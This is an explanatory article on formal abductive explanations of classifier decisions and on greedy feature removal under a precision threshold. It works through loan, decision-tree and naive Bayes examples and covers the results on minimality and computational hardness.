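# Shrinking a formal explanation to an approximate one: greedy feature removal under a precision threshold

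## What is a formal explanation, and why make it approximate?

A formal explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. If a bank's classifier turns down a loan application, a formal explanation lists entries on the form that lead to a refusal no matter what the other entries are. The guarantee is logical, so anyone with the classifier can verify it. Better-known methods such as LIME and SHAP score features from the classifier's responses to altered inputs, and they don't provide this guarantee. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, point out that an explanation without such a guarantee can fit an approved application and a declined one equally well, in which case the declined applicant learns nothing from it.

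The guarantee can make a formal explanation long, because ruling out every exception, even those that almost never arise, can take most of the features on the form. An approximate explanation relaxes the guarantee, so that its features need to secure the decision only for a chosen share of inputs, such as 95%. Algorithms often look for one greedily, dropping features one at a time for as long as the share stays high enough.

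### Exact explanations

A loan classifier with three yes/no features is small enough to check by hand. Feature 1 has the value 1 if the applicant has a guarantor, feature 2 if the applicant has debt, and feature 3 if the applicant's income is stable. The classifier approves the loan if income is stable and there is either a guarantor or no debt:

κ(x) = 1 exactly when x₃ = 1 and (x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0)

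The classifier κ (kappa) is a function that assigns a class to every point x in the feature space F, the set of all possible combinations of feature values. Here F has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points, and the classes are 1 (approve) and 0 (refuse). An instance is a point v together with its class c = κ(v). The applicant in this example has a guarantor, some debt and a stable income, so v = (1, 1, 1) and c = 1.

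A set S of features is *sufficient* for this instance if fixing them at the applicant's values forces the decision:

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c

The set of all three features is trivially sufficient, because only the applicant's own form agrees with it. The set {1, 3} is also sufficient, because an applicant with a guarantor and a stable income gets the loan whether or not they have debt. Feature 3 alone is not sufficient, because an applicant with a stable income, debt and no guarantor is refused. Feature 1 alone is not sufficient either, because any applicant with a guarantor but an unstable income is refused.

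An *abductive explanation* (AXp for short) is a sufficient set with nothing to spare:

S is sufficient, and for every j in S, the set S without j is not sufficient

To check that a sufficient set S is minimal, it is enough to try removing one feature at a time. Sufficiency is *monotone*: a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. So if any smaller subset of S were sufficient, S with some single feature removed would be sufficient too. For the loan applicant, {1, 3} is the only abductive explanation, because the only other sufficient set, {1, 2, 3}, includes feature 2 unnecessarily. One can read the explanation as the rule "if there is a guarantor and income is stable, then approve".

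Many instances have more than one abductive explanation. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives the example of a university admissions classifier with four yes/no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed, and grades good enough. An applicant with all four is admitted, and this decision has three explanations: experience and grades; experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and grades. They differ in length, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

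The logician W. V. Quine defined a *prime implicant* of a Boolean function as a set of conditions (such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0) that together guarantee the function is true, but no longer do if any one is removed. Shih and colleagues later applied this to classifiers and called the result a prime implicant explanation. They compiled a Bayesian network classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the same yes/no answers as the classifier, and then read the prime implicants off the graph.

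*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) arrives at the same kind of explanation through abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Here the hypotheses are the feature values and the observation is the decision. The method needs no compilation and works for any classifier that can be written as constraints for an automated solver, including neural networks. The solver checks whether a given set of feature values still entails the decision. An abductive explanation is also called a "sufficient reason". The definition has hardly changed since. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses it for neural networks with numerical inputs, where each free feature may take any value between a lower and an upper bound.

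### How long exact explanations get

Ignatiev and his co-authors measured the length of abductive explanations for small neural networks on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features. The average explanation kept between 28.5% and 86.7% of the features, depending on the dataset, with a mean of 60.5%. On nine of the datasets, the average explanation had more than seven features, and some explanations kept every feature. They also explained networks that tell two handwritten digits apart in 784-pixel images, where the average explanation kept 63.92% of the pixels, or about 500.

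The shortest exact explanations are only modestly shorter than ordinary ones. The search for them finished within the half-hour limit on nine of the datasets, where they kept 52.6% of the features on average. Ordinary abductive explanations kept about 58% on the same nine, going by the paper's averages. Making explanations much shorter than this requires loosening the guarantee.

For example, Shih and his co-authors built a classifier that infers the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Across all its possible decisions, it has 506 prime implicant explanations, which contain 9 to 13 votes each. One Republican's record alone has 30 of these explanations. Length also depends on the classifier, because some classifiers compute functions that need fewer features to settle a decision. When Ignatiev and colleagues had four neural networks classify the same member's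 record, they obtained explanations of 3 to 5 votes.

### Is a long explanation a bad one?

The argument for shrinking a formal explanation is that people may struggle to understand a long one. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) says that exact explanations can exceed people's cognitive limits. It cites George Miller's 1956 psychology paper, famous for its estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the same motivation. Ignatiev and his co-authors had earlier called it "generally accepted" that small explanations are easier to understand.

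All of this is an assumption. The papers are about algorithms, and their experiments measure explanations and running times but don't test readers. Miller's number also fits poorly, since it concerns what people can keep in mind unaided, while someone reading an explanation usually has it in front of them. Seven may still be a sensible target for a designer, but nobody derived it from how people use sets of features.

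User studies partly support the assumption. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on whether they answered correctly. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) ranks what slowed people when they read decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. New intermediate concepts slowed them most, followed by the size of the explanation, while repeated variables made relatively little difference. The researchers expected these delays to turn into mistakes under time pressure.

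A more recent experiment comes closer to feature removal. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught people to classify invented kinds of flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Participants saw two examples of each kind with an explanation, then judged six new specimens without an explanation. Some participants received the full explanation. For others, the researchers removed irrelevant details, clustered related ones (merging "water" and "mud" into "water or mud"), or did both.

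Clustering improved accuracy over the full explanation (p = 0.009), and so did the two operations together (p = 0.016). Removal alone brought no significant gain in accuracy. The paper credits removal with making people faster, but the significant gain in speed over the full explanation that it reports is for the group that got both operations. Only 15 people saw explanations with removal alone, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. (The paper gives its sample as 99 people, while its four groups add up to 97.)

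The shortened explanations in this experiment also differ from approximate ones, because the details that the researchers removed made no difference to any specimen in the study. If every flower has spiky leaves, for example, an explanation loses nothing by omitting them. None of the three studies tested explanations that were shortened by allowing exceptions. The evidence suggests that short explanations are quicker to use, but it doesn't show whether people understand a classifier better or worse from a short explanation that is sometimes wrong.

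### Precision and the threshold

To admit exceptions in a controlled way, one has to count them. The *precision* of a set S is the share of inputs agreeing with the instance on S that receive the same decision:

precision(S) = (number of x in F that agree with v on S and have κ(x) = c) ÷ (number of x in F that agree with v on S)

The *error* is 1 minus the precision. For the loan applicant, all eight subsets of the features fit in a short table.

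| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Points that agree | Approved among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| {1} guarantor | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| {2} debt | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| {3} stable income | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {1, 2} guarantor, debt | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} guarantor, stable income | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {2, 3} debt, stable income | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

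The row for {3} covers the four of the eight possible applicants who have a stable income. The classifier approves three of them and refuses the one who has debt and no guarantor, so the precision is 3/4. The sufficient sets are those with precision 1. Surprisingly, removing feature 2 from {2, 3} raises the precision, which matters later.

The user now chooses a *threshold* T, the lowest precision he or she will accept. A set S is *T-sufficient* if

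precision(S) ≥ T

With T = 1, this is ordinary sufficiency. With T = 0.75, the set {3} qualifies, and the explanation shrinks from "guarantor and stable income" to "stable income", but it is wrong for one in four of the applicants it covers. With T = 0.95, {3} does not qualify, and only the two exact sets remain.

The trade-off can be much better than that. The decision-tree paper by Izza and colleagues has a small example with three features and 32 possible inputs. For one instance, features 1 and 3 form an abductive explanation, but feature 3 alone has a precision of 15/16, so accepting one exception in sixteen cuts the explanation in half.

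Counting this way gives every point of the feature space the same weight, even though some combinations of values are more common than others among real applicants. Precision here means this uniform count unless another distribution is named.

Anchors are sets of feature values that very probably keep the decision unchanged under some chosen distribution of inputs. Shih and his co-authors already described them as a probabilistic extension of their own exact explanations. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) gave the definition that the later formal work builds on. The definition applies to Boolean functions with independent, uniformly distributed inputs and calls a T-sufficient set a δ-relevant set, with δ in place of T. Every set, even the empty one, qualifies at δ = 0, and the set of all features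 qualifies at any δ. In general, a higher δ requires a larger set.

Izza and colleagues, in their paper on probabilistic abductive explanations, extended the definition to features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes. They call a T-sufficient set a "weak probabilistic AXp", where "weak" means that the set may still contain unnecessary features, as {1, 2, 3} does for the loan applicant.

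There are three ways to require that a T-sufficient set S contain no such surplus:

- S is *locally minimal* if its precision falls below T whichever single feature one removes.
- S is *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of S is T-sufficient.
- S is *minimum-size* if no T-sufficient set has fewer features than S.

For the loan applicant and T = 0.75, the set {3} meets all three conditions. Removing feature 3 would leave the empty set, whose precision of 3/8 is below T.

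## How does greedy feature removal work, step by step?

Before a greedy algorithm drops a feature, it computes the precision of the set that would remain, and it goes ahead only if that precision is at or above the threshold T. One run through the features in a fixed order is a *deletion pass*. Izza and colleagues give it in their paper on probabilistic abductive explanations, in essentially this form:

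```
S ← starting set (for example, all features)
for each feature i in S, in a fixed order:
    if precision(S without i) ≥ T:
        S ← S without i
return S
```

The full set of features is a safe starting set because its precision is always 1. Any other T-sufficient set also works, though the choice can affect the result. The order in which features are considered for removal can also affect the result, so implementations usually rank the features first.

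The procedure is much older than its use on classifiers. Izza and colleagues trace it at least to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and note that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century work, citing John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). With the precision threshold T set to 1, it computes an ordinary abductive explanation.

A pass over m features needs m precision computations because it checks each feature only once. For 20 features, that is 20 computations, while a search through all subsets would need 1,048,576. The pass never rechecks a feature it has kept, so the final set may still contain one that could be removed without precision falling below the threshold.

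At each step, the program compares the precision of the whole remaining set with the same threshold T. The returned set therefore has a precision of at least T, whatever the order of removals, provided that the program computes precision correctly. If earlier removals have brought the precision close to T, a later one can lower it only slightly. If the program instead allowed each removal to lower the current precision by up to 5%, ten removals could bring it down to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, even though each loss was small.

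### Counting on a decision tree

Computing precision directly from its definition means going through every point that agrees with the instance, and 20 features with four values each already have about a trillion combinations. For some classifiers, a much faster method gives exactly the same number.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each answer leads to another test or to a class. Every point follows exactly one path from the top of the tree to a class, so one can count the points on each path separately and add up the counts.

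To count the points on a path that agree with the instance on S, multiply one factor per feature:

- A feature in S contributes 1 if the instance's value fits the path, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A feature outside S contributes the number of its values that fit the path.

If a path doesn't test some feature, all of that feature's values fit. The precision is then

precision(S) = (sum of the products over paths that end in the instance's class) ÷ (sum of the products over all paths)

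One such computation takes time roughly proportional to the number of paths times the number of features, and the deletion pass repeats it once per feature. The total time is polynomial in the size of the tree, even when the feature space is very large.

The 32-point example mentioned earlier, in which feature 3 alone has a precision of 15/16, comes from a small tree. Features 1 and 2 have four possible values each, and feature 3 has two. The class is 1 if exactly one of features 1 and 2 has the value 1, or if neither does and feature 3 has the value 2. These are its five paths:

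| Path | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 1 | 2, 3 or 4 | any | 1 |
| P₂ | 2, 3 or 4 | 1 | any | 1 |
| P₃ | 2, 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Q₁ | 1 | 1 | any | 0 |
| Q₂ | 2, 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 |

The instance v = (4, 4, 2) follows P₃ to class 1. With T = 0.93, the pass starts with {1, 2, 3} and tests the features for removal in numerical order.

To test feature 1, the program computes the precision of {2, 3}. On path P₁, one value of feature 1 fits, and the instance's values of features 2 and 3 both fit, so the product is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. On P₃, three values of feature 1 fit, so the product is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. The other paths contribute nothing, because P₂ and Q₁ require feature 2 to be 1 and Q₂ requires feature 3 to be 1. All 1 + 3 = 4 points are in class 1, so the precision is still 1 and the program removes feature 1.

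Removing feature 2 would leave only {3}. P₁ then contributes 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 points, P₂ contributes 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, and P₃ contributes 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. Q₁ contributes one point, (1, 1, 2), which is the only exception to the rule "if feature 3 is 2, then the class is 1". The precision is 15/16 = 0.9375, just above T, so the algorithm removes feature 2 too.

Removing feature 3 would leave no features, so the precision would be the share of all 32 points in class 1, which is 21/32, or about 0.66. This is far too low, so the pass keeps feature 3 and returns {3}.

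| Points counted | {1, 2, 3} | {2, 3} | {3} | no features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| P₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| P₃ | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Q₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Q₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Class 1 / all | 1/1 | 4/4 | 15/16 | 21/32 |

If the arithmetic is correct, each column adds up to the number of combinations of the free features: 1, 4, 4 × 4 = 16, and 4 × 4 × 2 = 32.

The outcome depends on the threshold. At T = 0.95, a precision of 0.9375 would have been too low, and the pass would have returned {2, 3}. Like {1, 3}, this set is an exact abductive explanation, because features 1 and 2 are interchangeable in the tree.

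The program can begin with only some of the features. In experiments on decision trees, Izza and colleagues began with the features on the instance's path. These are always sufficient, because any point that agrees with the instance on them follows the same path to the same class.

### Decision diagrams and circuits

A decision diagram is like a tree whose branches can merge again. Merging saves space, but even a small diagram may have so many paths that counting path by path takes exponential time. If every path tests the features in the same order, and none more than once, the program can count faster by working from the bottom up and computing the number of suitable points below each node.

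For example, the loan classifier's diagram could test for a stable income first, then a guarantor, then debt. Computing the precision of {3} (stable income) starts at the debt node. Applicants without debt get the loan and applicants with debt don't, so the count is 1 + 0 = 1. At the guarantor node, having a guarantor leads straight to approval, and that branch contributes 2 points because debt can take either value. The branch without a guarantor leads to the debt node, which contributes 1, so the count is 2 + 1 = 3. Income is in S, so only the stable-income branch counts at the income node, and the count stays 3. Three of the four agreeing points are approvals, so the precision is 3/4, the same as from listing them all.

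The same idea works for circuits in deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF). These are formulas for yes/no features, built from "and" and "or" under two restrictions. Parts joined by "and" have no features in common, so one can multiply their counts. Alternatives joined by "or" can never be true together, so one can add their counts, after adjusting for any feature that appears in only one alternative. Computing a precision takes polynomial time in the size of the ordered diagram or d-DNNF circuit.

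### Naive Bayes classifiers

A naive Bayes classifier estimates how likely each class is, assuming that features are independent within a class. With two classes, taking logarithms turns the decision into a sum of a base score and a fixed positive or negative weight for each feature value. The classifier predicts class 1 if the total is above zero. The precision of S is the share of settings of the free features that keep the total above zero.

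There may be exponentially many settings, but a lot of them lead to the same subtotal, and one can treat these together. Izza and Marques-Silva, in *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, do this with dynamic programming, which means solving small versions of a problem first and reusing the answers. In one of their examples, there are four features with values 1, 2 or 3, and the class is 1 if the values add up to at least 8. Let C(k, s) be the number of ways in which the first k features can add up to at least s. The fourth feature contributes 1, 2 or 3, which leaves at least 7, 6 or 5 for the other three:

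C(4, 8) = C(3, 7) + C(3, 6) + C(3, 5) = 10 + 17 + 23 = 50

So 50 of the 81 points are in class 1. In general, C(k, s) is the sum of C(k − 1, s − w) over the weights w that feature k can contribute. The paper reverses the signs to match the knapsack problem, but the counts are the same. A feature in S has only one possible value, so it contributes one term. If S contains feature 2 with the value 1 and feature 4 with the value 3, the other two features need to add up to at least 4. They do in 6 of 9 cases, so the precision is 2/3.

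The program stores these counts in a table with one column per possible subtotal, so the weights must be whole numbers. The original weights are logarithms, so the program scales them up and rounds them. With m features and W columns, the time grows in proportion to m² × W, and each extra decimal place makes W about ten times larger. Computer scientists call this *pseudo-polynomial* time because it is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in how many digits they have. For one dataset with 23 features, the average time per explanation rose from 1.27 seconds with three decimal places to 10.08 seconds with four.

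A second example in both papers shows a pass in which the program has to keep a feature early on. As Izza and colleagues describe it, the classifier guesses whether a listener is young from which of five radio stations he or she likes. The base score is −2.19, and the weights are as follows:

| Station | Listener likes it | Listener doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | −2.97 |
| 2 | −2.95 | 2.95 |
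| 3 | −2.83 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −1.32 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 3.46 | −2.97 |

The instance is a listener who likes only stations 1 and 5. The total is 9.25, so the classifier's answer is "young". Even if the listener's views on stations 3 and 4 were as unfavourable to this answer as possible, the total would be 3.53, so {1, 2, 5} is sufficient. It is also an abductive explanation, and the pass starts from it with T = 0.85:

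1. Without feature 1, the set {2, 5} has a precision of 6/8 = 0.75. Feature 1 stays.
2. Without feature 2, the set {1, 5} has a precision of 7/8 = 0.875. Feature 2 goes.
3. Without feature 5, the set {1} has a precision of 9/16 ≈ 0.56. Feature 5 stays.

The result is {1, 5}. Rounding the weights above too coarsely would change these precisions. For example, a listener who likes only stations 3 and 5 has a total of −0.41 and is classified as "old". With the whole-number weights that both papers print for this example, the same listener is classified as "young", and the precision of {2, 5} rises to 7/8. A pass using those weights would drop feature 1 at the start and return {2, 5}, whose true precision of 0.75 is below the threshold.

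The experiments used three decimal places, which barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy, so errors of this kind should be much rarer there. But the method's counts are exact only for the rounded classifier, so an explanation that only just meets the precision threshold could in principle fail for the original one.

### Why fast removal depends on fast counting

All these methods make the deletion pass fast by making counting fast. Izza and colleagues prove a close connection between the two for classifiers with yes/no features. Their result concerns any type of formula or diagram that allows *conditioning* in polynomial time, which means plugging in values for some features and getting a formula or diagram of the same type for the rest. For such a type, they show that a program can find a locally minimal T-sufficient set in polynomial time, for every T, if and only if a program can count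 the points in a class in polynomial time. (Logicians call these points "models" and the task "model counting".)

If counting takes polynomial time, so does a deletion pass, since it needs only one count per feature. Izza and colleagues use a single pass here, which may leave a feature that could still be removed. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing guarantees a locally minimal set. Every pass but the last removes at least one feature, so a set of m features needs at most m + 1 passes, and the total time stays polynomial.

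The converse uses the empty set, which has no features to remove and is therefore locally minimal whenever it is T-sufficient. With m yes/no features, it is T-sufficient when at least T × 2ᵐ points have the instance's class. We can therefore count the points in that class by checking whether the empty set is locally minimal for different values of T.

For the loan classifier, which has eight points, three questions are enough to count the approved points. The empty set doesn't qualify at T = 1/2, so the classifier approves fewer than four points. It does qualify at T = 1/4, so there are at least two. It also qualifies at T = 3/8, so there are exactly three. For m features, about m questions suffice, because each one halves the range of possible counts.

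The proof of the converse also has a small gap. It assumes that one can test the empty set, but a program that finds *some* locally minimal set might return a different one even when the empty set qualifies. The argument still holds for the test used in the deletion pass. If a program can quickly decide whether any given set, including the empty set, has a precision of at least T, then it can also count quickly.

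This rules out a shortcut that would keep the exact threshold test but avoid the difficulty of counting. For classifiers such as large neural networks, where no fast exact method of counting is known, the pass can stay the same, but the precision used in its test has to be obtained another way. In their 2023 paper on locally minimal explanations, Izza and colleagues estimate it by random sampling or approximate model counting, so a feature may occasionally be removed or kept because of an estimation error.

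## Does the procedure stop at a set that cannot be made smaller?

When the threshold T is 1, one deletion pass leaves a set of features that has no smaller sufficient subset. When T is below 1, a pass can return a set that still contains a removable feature. Even if removing any one feature would drop precision below the threshold, a far smaller subset may still meet it.

### Why one pass is enough at T = 1

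The proof uses monotonicity twice. Let S be the set that the pass returns, and let j be any feature in S.

1. When the pass tested j, the current set R contained all of S, and perhaps some features that the pass dropped later. The pass kept j, so R without j was not sufficient. S without j is a subset of R without j, and taking features away never makes an insufficient set sufficient. So S without j is not sufficient either, and S is locally minimal.
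2. If removing any single feature makes a sufficient set insufficient, removing several does too, as explained earlier for abductive explanations. So S is also subset-minimal.

When T is below 1, both steps can fail because T-sufficiency is not monotone. In the loan example, {3} (stable income) has a precision of 3/4, while {2, 3} (debt and stable income) has a precision of 1/2, so only the shorter set qualifies at T = 0.75.

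### How removing a feature can raise precision

Suppose that S contains feature j, which has d possible values. Keep the other features in S at the instance's values, set feature j to some value a, and let p(a) be the share of the agreeing points that are in the instance's class. Then

precision(S) = p(vⱼ)

precision(S without j) = the average of p(a) over all d values a

Dropping feature j merges d groups of points, one for each value of j. The groups are equally large, so the precision of the merged group is the plain average of their precisions. (Under a non-uniform distribution, it would be a weighted average.) Precision therefore rises whenever the group with the instance's own value has below-average precision.

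Among applicants with a stable income, the classifier approves half of those with debt and all of those without, which averages to 3/4. Our applicant has debt, which counts against approval, so removing debt from the explanation raises its precision from 1/2 to 3/4.

This can't cause a problem at T = 1. An average of shares equals 1 only if every share is 1, so if S without j is sufficient, S is too. But an average can easily reach 0.9 while one of the shares is well below 0.9.

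### A single pass can miss a removable feature

With T = 0.75 and the order 1, 2, 3, the deletion pass on the loan example goes as follows:

1. Without feature 1, the set {2, 3} has a precision of 1/2. Feature 1 stays.
2. Without feature 2, the set {1, 3} has a precision of 1. Feature 2 goes.
3. Without feature 3, the set {1} has a precision of 1/2. Feature 3 stays.

The pass returns {1, 3}, which is not even locally minimal, because {3} alone has a precision of 3/4 and meets the threshold. The guarantor was needed only while the debt was also in the set, and the pass did not test the guarantor again after removing the debt.

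Izza and colleagues present the single pass as an algorithm for computing a locally minimal set, both in their paper on probabilistic abductive explanations and in their later paper on locally minimal explanations. The loan example is a counterexample, which readers can check against the table of eight precisions.

The repeated passes described earlier solve this problem. In this example, the second pass drops feature 1 and keeps feature 3. Other published procedures have the repetition built in. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) use a loop that restarts from the first feature after every removal. They apply it to exact explanations and, with T below 1, to one family of classifiers.

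*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) tests all remaining features in each round and removes the one whose removal leaves precision highest. In the loan example, this rule drops feature 2, then feature 1, and stops at {3}. As printed, the loop continues only while every possible removal would meet the threshold, so it would stop at {1, 2, 3}, but the paper's discussion of the result makes sense only if one such removal is enough to continue. With 20 features, the procedure can take 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 precision computations instead of 20.

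### When no single removal works

Repeating the procedure doesn't help if shortening the explanation requires removing several features at once. For example, a classifier with ten yes/no features could assign an instance to class c, the ten inputs that differ from it in exactly one feature to the other class, and all remaining inputs to class c.

If f features are free, 2ᶠ points agree with the instance on the rest, and f of these points are exceptions. The precision is therefore 1 − f/2ᶠ, whichever features are free:

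| Features kept | Points that agree | Exceptions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 0.844 |
| 4 | 64 | 6 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 128 | 7 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 256 | 8 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 512 | 9 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.990 |

At T = 0.9, the deletion pass tries removing each of the ten features, finds a precision of 1/2 every time, and returns all ten. This set is locally minimal. But the empty set has a precision of 1014/1024, so no features are needed. To get from all ten features to the empty set, a program would have to remove at least six features in one step. If it tried removing all pairs first, then all groups of three, four and five, it would compute another 627 precisions before finding a set that meets the threshold.

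Arenas and colleagues give an example with three features and T = 5/8. The full set passes, removing any single feature makes it fail, and the empty set passes. Only one classifier meets these conditions. It puts the three inputs that differ from the instance in exactly one feature in the other class, and the remaining five in the instance's class.

Testing the empty set at the start would not solve the problem, as adding an eleventh feature shows. Suppose the classifier follows the old rule when feature 11 has the instance's value, and always chooses the other class when it doesn't. The empty set then has a precision of only 1014/2048, or about 0.495, while feature 11 alone has 1014/1024. At T = 0.9, removing any single feature from the full set still lowers the precision to 1/2, so a greedy program returns all eleven features, although feature 11 alone would be enough. The gap grows without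 limit as more features of the same kind are added.

The classifier doesn't have to be large, either. A decision tree for the ten-feature example can compare the features with the instance's values one by one and stop at the second difference. This tree has 56 paths: one with no differences, ten with a single difference, and 45 for the possible positions of the first two differences.

The example is extreme, but part of the difficulty arises for any classifier with yes/no features. With f features free, a single exception lowers precision by 1/2ᶠ. At T = 0.95, one exception is too many when four features are free (15/16 = 0.9375) but acceptable when five are (31/32 ≈ 0.969). So a pass that starts from all features can't admit any exceptions in its first four removals. If the instance's only exact explanation consists of all its features, the pass can't remove anything for any T above 1/2,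 however precise some of the smaller sets are.

### QuickXplain and progression search

Izza and colleagues mention two alternatives to the deletion pass, QuickXplain and progression search. Both remove features in groups to save time.

Ulrich Junker proposed QuickXplain in 2004. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) proves step by step that it works for monotone properties. Applied to explanations, QuickXplain splits the features into two halves and tests whether the first half is enough by itself. If so, it discards the second half after that one test. If not, it keeps the first half in place and splits the second half again to find which of its features to keep. It then does the same with the first half, while keeping the features it selected from the second.

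Progression search removes one feature, then two, then four, doubling the group size after each success. When a removal fails, it uses binary search within the group to find a feature it has to keep.

Rodler's proof assumes that a set never loses the property when it grows, and that the empty set doesn't have the property. T-sufficiency can violate both assumptions. QuickXplain's result still always has a precision of at least T, because the algorithm discards a group only after testing everything that would remain. Progression search has the same guarantee because it tests the remaining set before each removal.

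Minimality doesn't survive. Both algorithms decide to keep a feature while other features are still present, and they don't reconsider the decision once those are gone. In the loan example with T = 0.75 and the features in the order 2, 3, 1, QuickXplain can proceed like this:

1. It tests {2, 3}, which has a precision of 1/2, so it keeps feature 1.
2. It tests {1}, which also has a precision of 1/2, so it needs something from {2, 3}.
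3. It tests {1, 2}, which has a precision of 1/2, so it keeps feature 3.
4. It tests {1, 3}, which has a precision of 1, so it discards feature 2.

The result is {1, 3} again, although {3} would do. (In the order 1, 2, 3, QuickXplain does find {3}.)

Removing features in groups can still help. In the ten-feature example with T = 0.84, a deletion pass returns all ten features because removing any one of them lowers the precision to 1/2. QuickXplain first tests features 1 to 5, which have a precision of 0.844, so it discards the other five at once. It then tests {1, 2} and {1}, which also pass, and returns {1}. It never tests the empty set, because Rodler's definition of a monotone property excludes it from the start. At T = 0.9, the first test fails and QuickXplain returns all ten features, as the deletion pass does.

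A program that uses either algorithm for approximate explanations should therefore test the remaining features one by one at the end, including the last one, and repeat until nothing changes. This guarantees only local minimality.

### Where single removals are enough

Arenas and colleagues prove that for *monotone classifiers*, every locally minimal set is also subset-minimal. "Monotone" here refers to feature values, not sets, and means that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the decision from "yes" to "no".

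This follows from the averaging rule. When the decision is "yes", a feature with the value 0 is at its less favourable value, so dropping it never lowers precision. As long as the set contains such a feature, a single removal passes. Once these are gone, only features with the value 1 remain. They are at their more favourable value, so dropping one never raises precision. If a smaller subset passes, features can therefore be added back to it one at a time, without lowering its precision, until only one is missing, which means that a single removal passes in this case too.

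The loan classifier is monotone if we rewrite feature 2 as "no debt", so {3}, the locally minimal set at T = 0.75, is also subset-minimal. The single pass failed here only because it tested the guarantor before dropping the debt. For a monotone classifier, one pass is enough if it starts with the features whose values count against the decision.

Two-class naive Bayes classifiers with yes/no features are also monotone after such rewriting, because each feature has one value that adds more to the total than the other. In the radio-station example, all five of the listener's answers favour "young", so removing one could not raise the precision. The result {1, 5} is therefore subset-minimal.

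For a monotone classifier, the loop used by Arenas and colleagues finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time if counting also takes polynomial time. The ten-feature classifier is not monotone, and rewriting its features cannot make it monotone, because one change reverses the decision and a second restores it.

Bassan and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by explaining a whole classifier instead of a single decision. They average a feature set's precision over all instances, fixing the features to each instance's own values, and prove that adding features never lowers this average. In the loan example, adding debt to {3} lowers the precision for our applicant from 3/4 to 1/2 but raises the average over all eight applicants from 0.8125 to 0.875.

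Fixing another feature divides the agreeing points into smaller groups. In a group where a share p of the points are approvals, the average precision is p² + (1 − p)². This function is convex, so dividing a group never lowers the overall average. A greedy program that uses average precision therefore stops at a subset-minimal set. But such a set shows which features the classifier's decisions generally depend on, and it may be a poor explanation for a particular applicant. When precision is measured for a single decision, Bassan and colleagues confirm that the greedy result need not be subset-minimal.

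### No fast method for all decision trees

Counting is fast on a decision tree, so one might hope for a cleverer algorithm that always finds a subset-minimal set. Arenas and colleagues show that this is very unlikely. Assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check, they prove two results for trees with yes/no features:

- For every fixed T above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum-size T-sufficient set.
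- No polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal T-sufficient set if the user can choose any T.

Earlier work had shown that finding a minimum-size set is hard at T = 1. The second result is more surprising, because a simple deletion pass finds a subset-minimal set at T = 1. This second result confirms a conjecture by Izza and his co-authors.

The proof centres on deciding whether a set of fixed features has a proper subset with at least the same precision. Arenas and colleagues show that this is NP-hard, even for decision trees. They start with the clique problem, which involves finding out whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all connected to one another. They translate it into a problem about a list of clauses, each with at most two conditions joined by "or". Some variables in the clauses already have values, and the task is to decide whether one can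 erase some of these values without lowering the average number of clauses satisfied when the missing values are filled in at random.

They then build a decision tree in which the precision of a set equals the expected share of satisfied clauses. Erasing a value can make some clauses more likely to be satisfied and others less likely, and the net effect depends on which other values are erased. Greedy removal ignores this dependence. The last part of the proof uses a more involved construction to show that a fast algorithm for finding subset-minimal sets would also answer the original question quickly.

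Both results concern the worst case, so they don't show how often the problem arises in typical trees. The paper leaves open whether finding a subset-minimal set is still hard when T is fixed in advance at a value such as 0.95.

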